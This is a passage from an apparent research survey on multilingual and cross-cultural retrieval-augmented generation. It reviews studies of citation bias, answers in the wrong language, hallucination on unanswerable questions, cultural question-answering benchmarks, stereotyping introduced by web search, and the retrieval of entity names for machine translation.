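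In a more controlled test, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (*Linguistic Nepotism*, 2025) gave models an English question, a set of relevant documents, and a sentence supported by one of those documents, then checked whether the model cited the right one. They then translated only that document and checked again. Llama-3.3 70B cited it correctly 85.9% of the time in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.6% in English to 30.4% in Swahili. Machine translation errors may explain part of the drop. The models also sometimes cited irrelevant English documents, and when the question was in another language, they favoured documents in that language. A user who follows the citations would then see fewer local sources than the search had found.

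Models also answer in the wrong language. In the version of XRAG with only English articles, all five models sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages, which Liu and colleagues counted as wrong. Mistral-large had the most trouble, and its accuracy fell from 43.3% on English questions to 18.9% on Arabic ones. The problem rarely appeared when half the articles were in the user's language. Ranaldi and colleagues, by contrast, found that models kept to the right language more often when the passages were all in English than when they came in many languages. Their passages could come from a dozen languages rather than two, which may explain the difference.

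It isn't clear that retrieval makes models answer in the wrong language more often. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often three small models answered MKQA questions in the right language. Adding retrieval lowered the rate from 72.3% to 66.3% for Qwen2.5-3B but raised it from 66.8% to 74.2% for Qwen3-8B.

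Passages from different languages can also contradict each other. For the question about English queens, one retrieved passage listed Matilda among the eight who ruled, while another, from Chinese Wikipedia, described her as a claimant to the throne. Political disputes produce sharper contradictions. Qi and colleagues found that most methods got much worse once a collection had more than two languages, which they attribute to conflicting facts. However, they didn't count the conflicts, and irrelevant passages could have the same effect. On CLIcK, for example, adding 12 other languages to a Korean search lowered the score of Lee and colleagues' small model by 2.7 points. Ranaldi and colleagues, by contrast, found that searching all languages was better on average than searching only English and the question's language.

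The last failure occurs when the search finds nothing relevant and the model answers anyway. Thakur and colleagues built a test for this in December 2023 called NoMIRACL. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions and judged up to ten retrieved passages for each one. For some questions, none of the passages held the answer. The model had to say either that the answer was present or that it didn't know, which gives two error rates:

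- hallucination rate: the share of questions without an answer in the passages for which the model says there is one;
- error rate: the share of questions with an answer in the passages for which the model says it doesn't know.

Llama-2 had a hallucination rate above 80%. GPT-4's was 35.5%, and Thakur and colleagues judged it the best balanced of the models. Mixtral had the lowest rate, at 17.4%, but it missed the answer more than 40% of the time when there was one. Rates varied widely by language. GPT-3.5's ranged from 25.2% in Swahili to 95.2% in Bengali. Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest rates overall. Their Wikipedias are small, so the wrong passages were probably less related to the question and easier to reject.

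Most attempted fixes reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Asking Mistral-7B to explain its reasoning lowered its hallucination rate from 40.0% to 30.3% but raised its error rate from 25.5% to 33.8%. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt raised the hallucination rate and lowered the error rate. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on similar questions raised both rates.

These models are now old, but related passages that don't answer the question still caused errors in later tests. In XRAG, GPT-4o answered 75.4% of English questions correctly when given only the two useful articles, and 62.4% when also given six unhelpful ones. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well be better at ignoring such passages.

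### Searching again when the first search fails

The designs so far search once and use whatever comes back. Several methods from 2026 check the results and change the search. CORAL, the system that Lee and colleagues propose, does this with two roles for a large language model, a planner and a critic:

1. The planner chooses which language editions of Wikipedia to search. For an English question about West Java, it often picks Sundanese and Indonesian.
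2. The retriever fetches five passages from each.
3. The critic scores every passage from 0 to 5 for relevance, usefulness, clarity and fit with the cultural context. The total is relevance plus half the sum of the other three. A passage needs at least 2 on each score and a total of at least 6 out of 12.5.
4. The critic decides whether the surviving passages are enough to answer the question.
5. If not, the planner reads the critic's comments, chooses the collections again and rewrites the query. In a sample of rewritten queries, just over half added detail to narrow the search.

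Finally, the best five passages go to the answering model. CORAL thus explicitly checks for the failure that NoMIRACL measures.

Lee and colleagues report a gain of up to 3.58 points on low-resource languages over the best simpler design. However, their results table shows a gain of 4.0 points on these languages, from 57.8% to 61.8%, and 3.58 points on medium-resource languages. On BLEnD, retrieval narrowed the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages from 13.6 points to 10.9, but only to 13.0 when a different model acted as planner and critic.

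Choosing the collection improved accuracy more than rewriting the query did. On CLIcK, choosing the collection raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.4%, and rewriting the query added another 1.5 points. But a 235-billion-parameter model did the choosing and criticising, while a 3-billion-parameter model gave the answers. The large model may already have known many of the answers and steered the search toward them. The simpler designs had its help only with translation. The results therefore don't show how much CORAL would help a large model that answers the questions itself.

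Other methods use reinforcement learning to train the answering model to search. The model makes several attempts at a question, and training adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. In LCRL, a version by Qi and colleagues, the model reasons about a question and decides whether to search. It first searches documents in the question's language, then those in all the other languages, and uses English documents for any further searches. This order keeps passages in other languages out of the prompt unless the model searches a second time.

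In ordinary training of this kind, all the attempts in a group answer one question in one language. LCRL groups attempts at the same question in several languages and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the rest. If the model does well in French and badly in Arabic, the training pushes it towards how it handled the French version. LCRL also lowers the reward for wrong answers that resemble each other, so the model doesn't settle on a shared mistake.

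On MKQA, Qwen3-8B's responses contained the correct answer 27.6% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 47.6% after LCRL training. Search-R1, an earlier search-training method, reached 40.6% when adapted to many languages. LCRL also raised the share of responses in the right language from 74.2% with ordinary retrieval to 99.4%. Plain fine-tuning reached 93.4%, so most of this gain doesn't require reinforcement learning.

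Much of the same team built *CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which searches in the same order but translates what it finds into the question's language rather than into English. The model then condenses the translated passages into short factual statements and checks them against what the first search found. The team tested it in four languages. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B's responses contained the correct answer.

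| | English | French | Thai | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 41.1% | 29.2% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 52.1% | 40.7% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Search-R1 | 63.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% | 16.9% |
| CroSearch-R1 | 67.7% | 54.0% | 24.4% | 17.5% |

Scores improved in every language and more than doubled in Arabic. But English gained 27 points and Arabic only 10, so the gap between them grew from 33 points to 50. Measured by character 3-gram recall, the training reward, the gap stayed at about 35 points. Removing the English documents sharply lowered scores in the other three languages, while removing any other language's documents had little effect on English scores.

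## Does retrieved cultural knowledge improve answers?

Retrieval greatly improves answers about culture when the corpus contains the relevant fact. It helps much less with everyday habits, such as when people eat dinner, because few people write them down. When Google researchers asked people to judge stories set in their own countries, retrieval made no measurable difference.

### Questions written from the articles being searched

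*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) reports a very large gain from retrieval. The questions came from LatamQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on Latin American culture that Karmim and colleagues built from Wikipedia. Each question was based on a different one of 5,848 Spanish articles on music, literature, film, folklore, food, dance, painting and crafts, and those same articles made up the retrieval corpus.

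The researchers chose a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, because retrieval would add little to a model that already knew the answers. They cut the articles into passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the model the five passages closest to each question. They also tried two methods based on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Error reduction |
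|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60.2% | |
| Similar triples, as text | 75.6% | 39% |
| Part of the graph, through a trained encoder | 89.7% | 74% |
| Five passages | 93.4% | 83% |

Allowing for lucky guesses, the model could answer about 47% of the questions on its own and 91% with passages, nearly twice as many.

This is close to a best case, because every question had its source article in the corpus and the retriever searched only the articles in the question's category. For a question about a film, for example, it never searched articles about songs. The search query also included the four answer options, which all came from the source article and so helped the retriever find it. A person asking a real question supplies no options. The error reduction of 83% is not far below the 91% that Goldman and colleagues reached without a search step.

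Retrieval also closed the gap between Spanish and Portuguese. Without it, the model correctly answered 60.1% of the literature questions in Spanish and 53.4% in Portuguese. With retrieved passages, it scored 93.2% in both. The comparison is loose because the Portuguese test covered only 397 articles, against 1,515 in Spanish, so finding the right passage was probably easier in Portuguese. Portuguese is also close to Spanish and has plenty of text online, so a language like Hausa would be a much harder test.

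In *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), several multilingual models struggled with questions about Bengali folk traditions, cooking and dialects. All of them improved substantially when the prompt included relevant context.

### Passages or a knowledge graph?

A triple might be (memela, comes from, Puebla). Triples take up less of the prompt than passages, and people can check and correct them one at a time. Poulenard and colleagues used a language model to extract them from the articles, which cost about 72 euros.

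The simplest way to use the graph is to rank every triple by its similarity to the question and put the best ones in the prompt. The other method, G-Retriever, looks for a connected piece of the graph. Each item in the graph earns a prize for its similarity to the question, and each link has a cost. The program picks the connected piece with the highest value of

total prizes − total cost of links

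A small trained network then turns that piece into a list of numbers, which goes in front of the prompt and acts like an extra word. The language model's own weights don't change.

Training improved accuracy more than the graph's structure did. When the researchers wrote out the selected piece of the graph as plain text and left out the trained network, accuracy was 73.1%, below the simple ranking. When they kept the training but replaced the graph network with an average of the embeddings in the piece, accuracy was 89.5%, almost the same as the full method. The training used other LatamQA questions, so part of the gain may come from training on similar questions rather than from the retrieved facts. The passage system was the most accurate, although it had no such training.

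Passages probably worked better than triples because converting text to triples loses information. Telling the extracting model which people, things and relations appear in LatamQA's questions raised the full method's accuracy to 91.4%, but developers of a working system can't know their users' questions in advance.

The graph method did better than passages in one category, food, by 93.0% to 87.4%. Articles about dishes share many words, and Poulenard and colleagues suggest that the passage retriever mixed them up. The graph method also used an average of 875 tokens of context, compared with 2,814 for passages.

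### Questions about everyday life

LatamQA's questions are about things that have Wikipedia articles, whereas those in BLEnD, a benchmark from 2024, are about what ordinary people do. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, describe how they built and later extended BLEnD. Native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, work and leisure, such as what time people in a region usually have dinner or what schoolchildren most often eat as a snack. Other local people then answered from their own experience, without using search engines or language models.

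The short-answer version accepts any answer that local people gave, ignoring small differences such as accents and word endings. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most common local answer, and the other three come from other countries.

Accuracy varies widely between cultures. On the original short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 without retrieval scored 80.2% on the United States and 32.4% on northern Nigeria in Hausa. Language explains only part of such gaps, since GPT-4.1 scored only 42.2% on Ethiopia even in English, compared with 35.4% in Amharic.

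Yam and Yam (2026), in *Pinetree at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, analysed thousands of mistakes made by a multiple-choice system and attributed them mainly to sparse knowledge rather than ideological slant. Error rates were highest on questions about family (21.0%) and work (20.5%). If they are right, retrieval could fix these mistakes, but only where someone has written the answers down. For example, an encyclopedia may describe every dish in a country but not include which one children take to school.

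### A purpose-built collection against the web

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval from a purpose-built corpus with search grounding, which retrieves from the open web through a search engine. They used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from BLEnD on ten countries: China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. Because every prompt was in English, the results concern gaps between cultures rather than languages.

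The purpose-built corpus combined four existing datasets, which included encyclopedic passages, short statements such as "Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria", and almost 23,000 descriptions of customs. For each question, the retriever fetched the five closest texts. In some runs, the model then kept only the texts it judged relevant.

The team tested the purpose-built corpus with three small models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B. They tested web search only with Gemini because the other two models' APIs did not offer it.

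On BLEnD, Gemini did best with web search and GPT-4o-mini with the purpose-built corpus, while OLMo did as well without retrieval as with its best retrieval setting. Across the three models, the best setting for the purpose-built corpus scored 80.5%, which was not significantly better than no retrieval (p = .09).

Web search did improve Gemini's accuracy significantly, but the average gain was small. The researchers give a test statistic of t = 6.49. For paired answers,

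t = average gain / (s / √n)

where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the change per question. A single question can only go from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or stay the same, so s can't be more than about 1. With n at about 34,000, the average gain can't be more than 6.49/√34,000, or about 3.5 percentage points.

Web search improved answers about Ethiopia much more than it did on average. Gemini alone answered 60.3% of the Ethiopian questions correctly. The best setting for the purpose-built corpus raised this to 62.9%, and web search raised it to 74.2%, cutting errors by about 35%. The average gain over all ten countries was at most 3.5 points, so web search must have helped considerably less in most of the others.

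One question asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia and offered Coffee, LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Without web search, Gemini chose Real Madrid, probably because its training text mentions the club so often. Web search found the correct answer, Coffee, which is short for Ethiopian Coffee, a football club in Addis Ababa. Yam and Yam found that globally famous brands accounted for only 2.5% of their system's mistakes, and nearly all of those were on this same question, asked about four cultures.

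The purpose-built corpus also covered countries unevenly. About 19% of the entries in one of its main sources and 25% in another concerned the United States, where the models needed the least help. The web is also biased towards Western sources, but it is so large that it is more likely than the corpus to contain a given fact about Ethiopia.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used NormAd, a set of roughly 2,600 questions about manners. Each question follows a short story and asks whether a character behaved acceptably in a given country. In one story, Sarah arrives at a gathering in Egypt and greets everyone individually before sitting down.

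Web search again gave Gemini its best results. The purpose-built corpus often returned text that matched the country or the situation but not both, which sometimes led the models to a wrong answer. The corpus still helped GPT-4o-mini when the prompt named only the country. When the prompt also stated the value to apply, such as respect and modesty, GPT-4o-mini did best without retrieval, probably because the prompt already contained most of the necessary information.

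### What the SemEval systems show

SemEval is a yearly series of language technology contests. For Task 7 in 2026, Ousidhoum and colleagues extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs, including Basque, Irish, and Tamil in Sri Lanka. More than 140 participants registered. The organisers report final entries from 62 teams in their summary but from 22 in the main text. Nineteen teams described their systems in papers. At least eight teams used retrieval.

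The top-ranked team in the short-answer track, king001, was one of them. *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Jin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches region-specific collections of cultural knowledge and passes the results to GPT-5.2-chat. On the newly written datasets, it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no retrieval.

The two systems used different models, so the tie doesn't show that retrieval was useless. A fair test would compare GPT-5.2-chat with and without the retrieved text. Despite the tied average, king001 beat GPT-4.1 by 10 points in Basque and 17 in Ecuadorian Spanish, but lost by 14 in Singaporean Tamil.

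king001's results on the older BLEnD questions were suspiciously good, at 93.6% or more for every language and culture. In Amharic it scored 97.8%, where GPT-4.1 managed 35.4%. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that newer Gemini and GPT models trained on it. A retrieval system could also pick up published answers if they found their way into its corpus. The 78.8% that Jin and colleagues report as their total combines the old and new questions, so it probably overstates how well the system would do on questions no one has seen.

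In the multiple-choice track, systems without retrieval took the top places. The table shows average scores on the new questions. For comparison, it includes the winning system, GUIR, and the organisers' GPT-4.1 baseline, neither of which used retrieval.

| System | What it searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GUIR | nothing | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | nothing | 92.7% |
| UTD-HLTRI (Japan only) | the web | 86.3% |
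| CultRAG | a knowledge base | 82.7% |
| Models Without Borders | the web | 82.3% |
| FLANS (three datasets only) | Wikipedia extracts and the web | 81.8% |
| Simorgh | a document collection | 77.0% |
| VerbaNexAI | the web | 10.2% |

Differences between the answering models explain much of this ranking. GUIR used GPT-5-mini, with several copies debating the hardest questions, while FLANS and Simorgh used smaller open models that run on modest hardware. VerbaNexAI scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a technical fault rather than bad passages. Tang, Meng and Jin (2026), in *chengtang at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, report that their retrieval system scored 96.4% over the whole test set using Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 Chat, although that total may include leaked questions.

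Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and test it again, are better evidence than ranks. Few of the retrieval teams provide one that isolates retrieval. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, ranked documents by

score = (0.4 × keyword score + 0.6 × embedding score) × (1 + bonus)

where the bonus is 0.3 if the text mentions a region and 0 otherwise. They conclude that retrieval made results more stable across languages than the model's stored knowledge alone. However, they never ran the model without retrieval, so they have no measurement to support this. Large gaps remained for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese.

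In *FLANS at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared web search alone with web search plus their own collection of Wikipedia extracts and facts. On multiple-choice questions, adding the collection raised accuracy in Chinese from 83.3% to 91.7% but lowered it in Spanish from 72.2% to 61.1%. On short-answer questions, it lowered accuracy in Chinese from 66.7% to 33.3%.

These results are very noisy. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 12 Chinese and 18 Spanish questions. If so, the multiple-choice differences amount to one question in Chinese and two in Spanish. Bogdanova and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt had a large effect. With their simpler system, which searched only the local collection, adding instructions on how to format the answer and analyse the question raised average short-answer accuracy from 16% to 44%. A team that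 adds retrieval and improves its prompt at the same time could easily attribute the prompt's gains to retrieval.

In the most relevant ablation, from CultRAG, retrieval improved performance on underrepresented cultures such as Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes reduced it on the UK and the US, according to Ousidhoum and colleagues. This would narrow the gap between cultures, partly by lowering the best results. CultRAG's designers suggest retrieving only when the model is unsure of its answer, which might keep the gains without the losses.

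### Why some gains are large and others small

These experiments differ most clearly in whether the corpus held the answer. In LatamQA it always did, and passages removed 83% of the small model's errors. In the Google study, the purpose-built corpus removed about 7% of Gemini's errors on Ethiopia, while web search removed 35%. The questions and the model were the same, so the difference came from the search. Coverage was probably not the only cause, since Google's search engine is also a better retriever than the one the researchers built. They blame both their corpus's coverage and their retriever for the weaker result.

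Limited coverage also helps explain the modest results of systems that search Wikipedia for everyday habits, such as CORAL, which gained 4 points on low-resource languages in BLEnD. A better retriever can't help if no article describes the habit. A collection of descriptions by local people might help more with these questions than a larger set of encyclopedia articles.

The benefit of retrieval also depends on how much the model already knows. Poulenard and colleagues chose a model that got 40% of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1 gets only 7% of the new multiple-choice questions in BLEnD wrong, so even perfect retrieval could raise its accuracy by only 7 points, while a distracting passage can cause it to miss any of the other 93%.

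In multiple choice, a retrieved passage can also help without containing the answer. In some runs with the purpose-built corpus, the model correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee even though none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. In one of these runs, the only retrieved text was about sport in Ethiopia generally. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that it steered the model away from teams from other countries, which is enough to solve the question because BLEnD takes its wrong options from other countries. An open-ended question about Ethiopia's favourite team would require a passage that names the club.

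Short answers are harder for models to produce and for researchers to score. GPT-4.1 averages 92.7% on the new multiple-choice questions and 59.5% on the short-answer ones. In theory, the lower score leaves retrieval more room to help, but some of the recorded errors are correct answers in unexpected wording. The GUIR team had people mark its Persian short answers, and their scores were 18 points higher than the automatic ones. If a retrieved passage leads the model to a correct answer that isn't on the list of accepted answers, the score won't improve.

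Some questions also have several reasonable answers. The model may retrieve a correct statement from a website that many people in a country eat dinner at 20:00, while BLEnD's local respondents answered 19:00. Retrieval would then lower the model's score, even though its answer would be no less useful to a visitor booking a table.

### Search and stereotypes

Web search made Gemini much more likely to give stereotyped answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used a test of about 4,600 questions, each of which describes a person by a single trait and asks which of four nationalities the person has. One of the four always matches a known stereotype. One question describes "a fighter" and offers Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. Nobody can tell a nationality from one trait, so the only correct response is a question mark, which the prompt offers as an option if the model is unsure.

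Gemini without retrieval had the best score of any combination the researchers tested. With web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. The researchers report t = 63.19 for the difference in accuracy over 4,600 questions. If search only turned right answers into wrong ones, this implies that accuracy fell by about 46 percentage points, and the net fall was larger if search also corrected some answers.

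The researchers suggest that pages found by search make stereotypes look like facts. Search may also make a model less likely to express uncertainty, since a prompt full of retrieved text implies that an answer exists. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The purpose-built corpus did not have the same effect on Gemini, which is surprising because it contained 6,871 sentences about stereotypes. These came from the same project as the test and took the form "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional." Across the three models combined, the best setting for this corpus did better than no retrieval. Labeling each belief as a stereotype may have helped the models avoid it, whereas a web page may simply repeat the belief.

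For Gemini, then, web search was the best source of facts but also led to the most stereotyping. Testing it only on BLEnD and NormAd would have shown only the benefit. The stereotype test measures whether a model applies stereotypes to individuals, not what values it expresses when asked for its opinion.

### Knowing facts and writing like a local

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested whether retrieval makes open-ended writing more culturally informed. They turned five questions each from BLEnD and NormAd into story requests. For example, "What is the most popular fruit in Mexico?" became a request for a story about people eating fruit in Mexico. Gemini answered each request for all ten countries in three ways: without retrieval, with relevant texts from the purpose-built corpus, and with web search.

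Nine people from each country rated the stories about their own culture from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly between methods (F = .18, p = .827). There was also no sign that retrieval helped in some countries but not others (F = .84, p = .651).

Ninety people in the study gave 30 ratings each, and the researchers calculated a 99.8% chance of detecting an effect of f = .2, which is conventionally between small and medium. They could have missed a smaller effect, but a large improvement in how local people judged the stories is unlikely.

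The researchers explain the contrast with BLEnD by distinguishing knowledge of facts about a culture, such as which team is popular in Ethiopia, from what they call cultural fluency, the ability to write and speak like someone who has lived in the culture. A foreigner who has read a good guidebook may know the names of many Mexican dishes and still write a dinner scene that Mexicans find unconvincing. Like the guidebook, retrieval adds facts but not experience of when people would mention them.

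One example fits this explanation. When Gemini wrote a story about people of different ages eating together in Mexico, both forms of retrieval led it to mention many specific dishes and games, while its story without retrieval was more generic. Across all the stories, however, retrieval didn't raise the ratings.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A factual question is about one particular thing, which the model may not know. A request for a story lets the model choose what to write about, so it can use the dishes and customs it already knows. The story about Mexico included mole poblano and tequila without retrieval. If the stories seldom needed facts the model lacked, retrieval had little chance to improve them, whatever its effect on fluency.

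In this test, Gemini sometimes used the web search results to write a summary of the subject instead of a story. The raters gave these summaries low scores for cultural awareness, which lowered the average for web search and may have hidden a benefit in the stories Gemini did write.

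## Do retrieved names, terms and grammar notes improve translation?

Unlike a model writing a story, a model translating a text has to mention whatever the source mentions. A film, dish or drug often has an established name in the other language that a word-for-word translation wouldn't produce. Looking up that name makes the model much more likely to get it right. Grammar notes on a language the model hardly knows add little once the prompt contains example sentences.

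Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of an Italian who asks about the plot of *Il Giovane Holden*. The title literally means "The Young Holden", which few English readers would recognise. The book is J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, known in French as *L'Attrape-cœurs*. A translator can't work out the English title from the Italian, even with a good dictionary, and has to know it or look it up. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that covers millions of people, places and works, lists names in many languages. A program can find the novel's entry there and add its Italian and English titles to the prompt.

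### The three studies in the survey

Of the five works that Qin and colleagues cite for retrieving cultural or professional knowledge, three concern translation or names. Only one of those three tests whether outside knowledge in the prompt improves sentence translation.

*Leveraging Multilingual Knowledge Graph to Boost Domain-specific Entity Translation of ChatGPT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Huawei's translation centre, describes a method for getting ChatGPT to use the right technical terms when translating from Chinese. A small model first picks out the terms in a sentence. The program then looks up each term in a knowledge graph and puts the terms it finds, with their translations, above the sentence, along with an instruction to follow them. The graph is really a glossary, since each triple consists of a term, its translation and the language pair.

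In a sentence about shining light on an optical fiber, ChatGPT on its own wrote "black fiber optic cable" instead of the expected term, "dark fiber". It used the expected term when the prompt included the glossary entries. The table shows how often ChatGPT used the expected terms in each field.

| Field | Without the glossary | With it | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 50.0% | 93.2% | 86% |
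| Wireless networks | 50.7% | 88.6% | 77% |
| Communication by visible light | 56.3% | 86.5% | 69% |
| News, English to Chinese | 73.7% | 90.5% | 64% |
| News, English to German | 78.5% | 86.9% | 39% |

These figures partly measure whether the model used the glossary's exact terms. ChatGPT lost credit for "immune suppression" because the expected term was "immunosuppression", which means the same, and for calling surgical implants "implants" because the glossary had "implantation". Matching the glossary may matter to a company that wants the same term in every manual, but replacing terms like these doesn't supply knowledge the model lacked.

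The translations as a whole improved less. Scores on COMET, a neural metric that compares a translation's meaning with that of a human translation, rose by 1.0 to 2.1 points in the three technical fields and fell slightly on news. Chinese, English and German all have plenty of text online, so the study is evidence about gaps between fields rather than between languages.

The second work, *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2023), examines the collection that a retriever would search. Human graders checked Wikidata's names for 1,000 popular subjects in each of ten languages. They judged 20% of the names wrong, such as "Oliver" for the footballer Olivier Giroud in Spanish, and found that 40% of the valid names were missing. Coverage was much worse for obscure subjects, falling below 15% in Japanese and Chinese.

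To fill these holes, the researchers asked machine translation systems, a search engine and GPT models for each name. The translation systems worked from several source languages, and each request included a short description so that the system could tell Apple the company from the fruit. The method keeps an answer if at least two other sources gave the same one. It scored 53.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong names, against 42.0 for GPT-4 alone. The added names and descriptions also helped programs link words in a text to the right entry and predict missing facts in a graph, but the researchers didn't test translated sentences.

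The third work, *Exploring Human-Like Translation Strategy with Large Language Models* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2023), has the model write its own notes instead of retrieving them. Before translating a sentence, the model prepares as a human translator might, by writing down the keywords with their translations, the topic, and a similar sentence with its translation. It then produces one translation with each kind of note and one without any, and a separate scoring model picks the best of the four. He and colleagues state that their method needs no dictionary, glossary or collection of examples, because the knowledge comes from the model itself.

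Much of the benefit came from having four translations to choose from. From English to Chinese, the method raised the COMET score of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, from 86.2 to 87.6, while choosing among four translations made without notes raised it to 86.9. Professional translators who marked errors in the English-to-Chinese output gave the full method an average penalty of 1.59, compared with 1.79 for choosing without notes and 1.94 for a single translation.

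The model's notes were often unreliable. Only 56% of its Chinese keywords appeared in the human translation, though some of the rest may have been acceptable synonyms. The model used 97% of its keywords when translating, so a wrong one would usually have ended up in the translation.

Notes like these may help a model recall a name it has stored, but they can't supply one it never learned. The results from He and colleagues therefore don't support the survey's claim that retrieving outside knowledge reduces knowledge gaps. The only support for that claim in translation comes from Zhang and colleagues' technical terms.

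### Names from Wikidata

The 2024 study by Conia and colleagues provides better evidence, because it tests names that are hard to guess. Their benchmark, XC-Translate, has about 5,000 short English questions for each of ten target languages. The researchers chose subjects whose English names differ by at least half from their names in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and from word-for-word translations of those names. Native speakers translated the questions and listed every acceptable form of each name. The score, M-ETA, is

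M-ETA = names translated in an acceptable form / all names

GPT-4 translated 25.3% of the names correctly and scored 82.1 on COMET. A system can therefore score well on a general measure of translation quality while getting most names wrong.

The researchers' own system, KG-MT, retrieves up to three Wikidata entries by comparing their embeddings with the question's. Each entry's embedding covers its description as well as its name, which helps distinguish a novel from a film with the same title. The system adds the entries' names in both languages to the end of the question and feeds the entries' embeddings directly into the translation model. Using both methods worked better than using either alone.

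With NLLB-200, a small translation model from Meta, KG-MT got 41.1% of the names right, compared with 17.9% without retrieval. The score rose from 1.8% to 39.6% in Thai, but only from 3.1% to 10.6% in Chinese, still below GPT-4's 19.9%. KG-MT isn't a pure prompting method, because the researchers fine-tuned the translation model to use the retrieved names.

The search placed the right entry among its top three results 92.1% of the time. The model's main weakness was in using the name it had been given. When the researchers supplied the right entry themselves, the score rose by only 11.6%, and the model still got about half the names wrong.

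### Larger models with the right name

Larger language models are much better at this. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned XC-Translate into a contest, and 25 teams submitted final results. The organisers provided the Wikidata identifier for each question's subject, and teams could use it if they declared that they had.

A University of Alberta team entered GPT-4o with and without this help. *UAlberta at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Shi, Basil and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's methods as a mix of prompt design, retrieval and worked examples. The scores below are the share of names translated correctly. They come from the provisional results on SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*.

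| Target language | GPT-4o alone | With the Wikidata entry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 57.0% | 89.3% | 32 points |
| Japanese | 52.4% | 90.3% | 38 points |
| Arabic | 44.0% | 91.7% | 48 points |
| Chinese | 39.0% | 81.2% | 42 points |
| Thai | 25.3% | 90.0% | 65 points |
| Average of all ten | 46.7% | 88.1% | 41 points |

Adding the entry removed about 78% of the errors. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten languages from 32 points to 11, because Thai, the weakest language, gained most.

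The benchmark favours this method, though, because it includes only subjects that have a name in Wikidata in both languages, and the human translators saw those names as hints. The answer was therefore always in the collection, as it was for the LatamQA questions that Poulenard and colleagues used. The subjects are also fairly well known. A village dish with no English entry couldn't be in the test, and the 2023 work on missing names suggests that its name would often be missing from Wikidata.

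Accuracy also falls when a system has to find the entry itself, though the size of the drop varies by system. One fine-tuned Llama model from the team Lunar got 87.3% of names right with the identifier and 62.9% without it. Another team, SALT, scored 80.0% with the identifier and 77.1% without it. The SALT comparison isolates the identifier's effect less well, because the leaderboard lists GPT-4o-mini as part of only the system without it.

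Singh, Goyal and Tiwary (2025), in *silp_nlp at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, found that their results depended heavily on how well a separate program recognised names in the source sentence. Their GPT-4o system averaged 13.5%, far below the Alberta team's GPT-4o without lookup. It scored under 3% in five languages, and its general translation quality also fell sharply in those languages, so something besides name recognition may have failed.

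Retrieving other material is no substitute for retrieving the name itself. The team RAGthoven's "GPT-4o + RAG" entry got 45.3% of names right, about the same as GPT-4o alone. Its "GPT-4o + Wikidata" entry scored 87.6%, and an entry combining both scored 88.5%. Since the labels separate RAG from Wikidata, the first system probably retrieved something other than the names, such as similar sentences.

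A model may not properly use a name given in the prompt. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a system that retrieves names and descriptions from Wikidata, translates the sentence with GPT-4o, and then has GPT-4o check the translation for the right name and overall quality. The system scored 88.5%, hardly more than the 88.1% that the Alberta team reached with the Wikidata entry. The check may have helped, but the leaderboard has no version of the system without it.

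Training a model on the names is an alternative to looking them up. Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas (2025), in *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, prepared 240,432 pairs of names from Wikidata and fine-tuned MarianMT, an older and much smaller translation model. The fine-tuned model got 24.6% of the Spanish names right. The models are too different for a fair comparison with GPT-4o's 89.3%, but the result shows that training a small model on a large list of names doesn't ensure that it can produce them. Looking names up also makes it possible to use the names of new films and corrected names without retraining.

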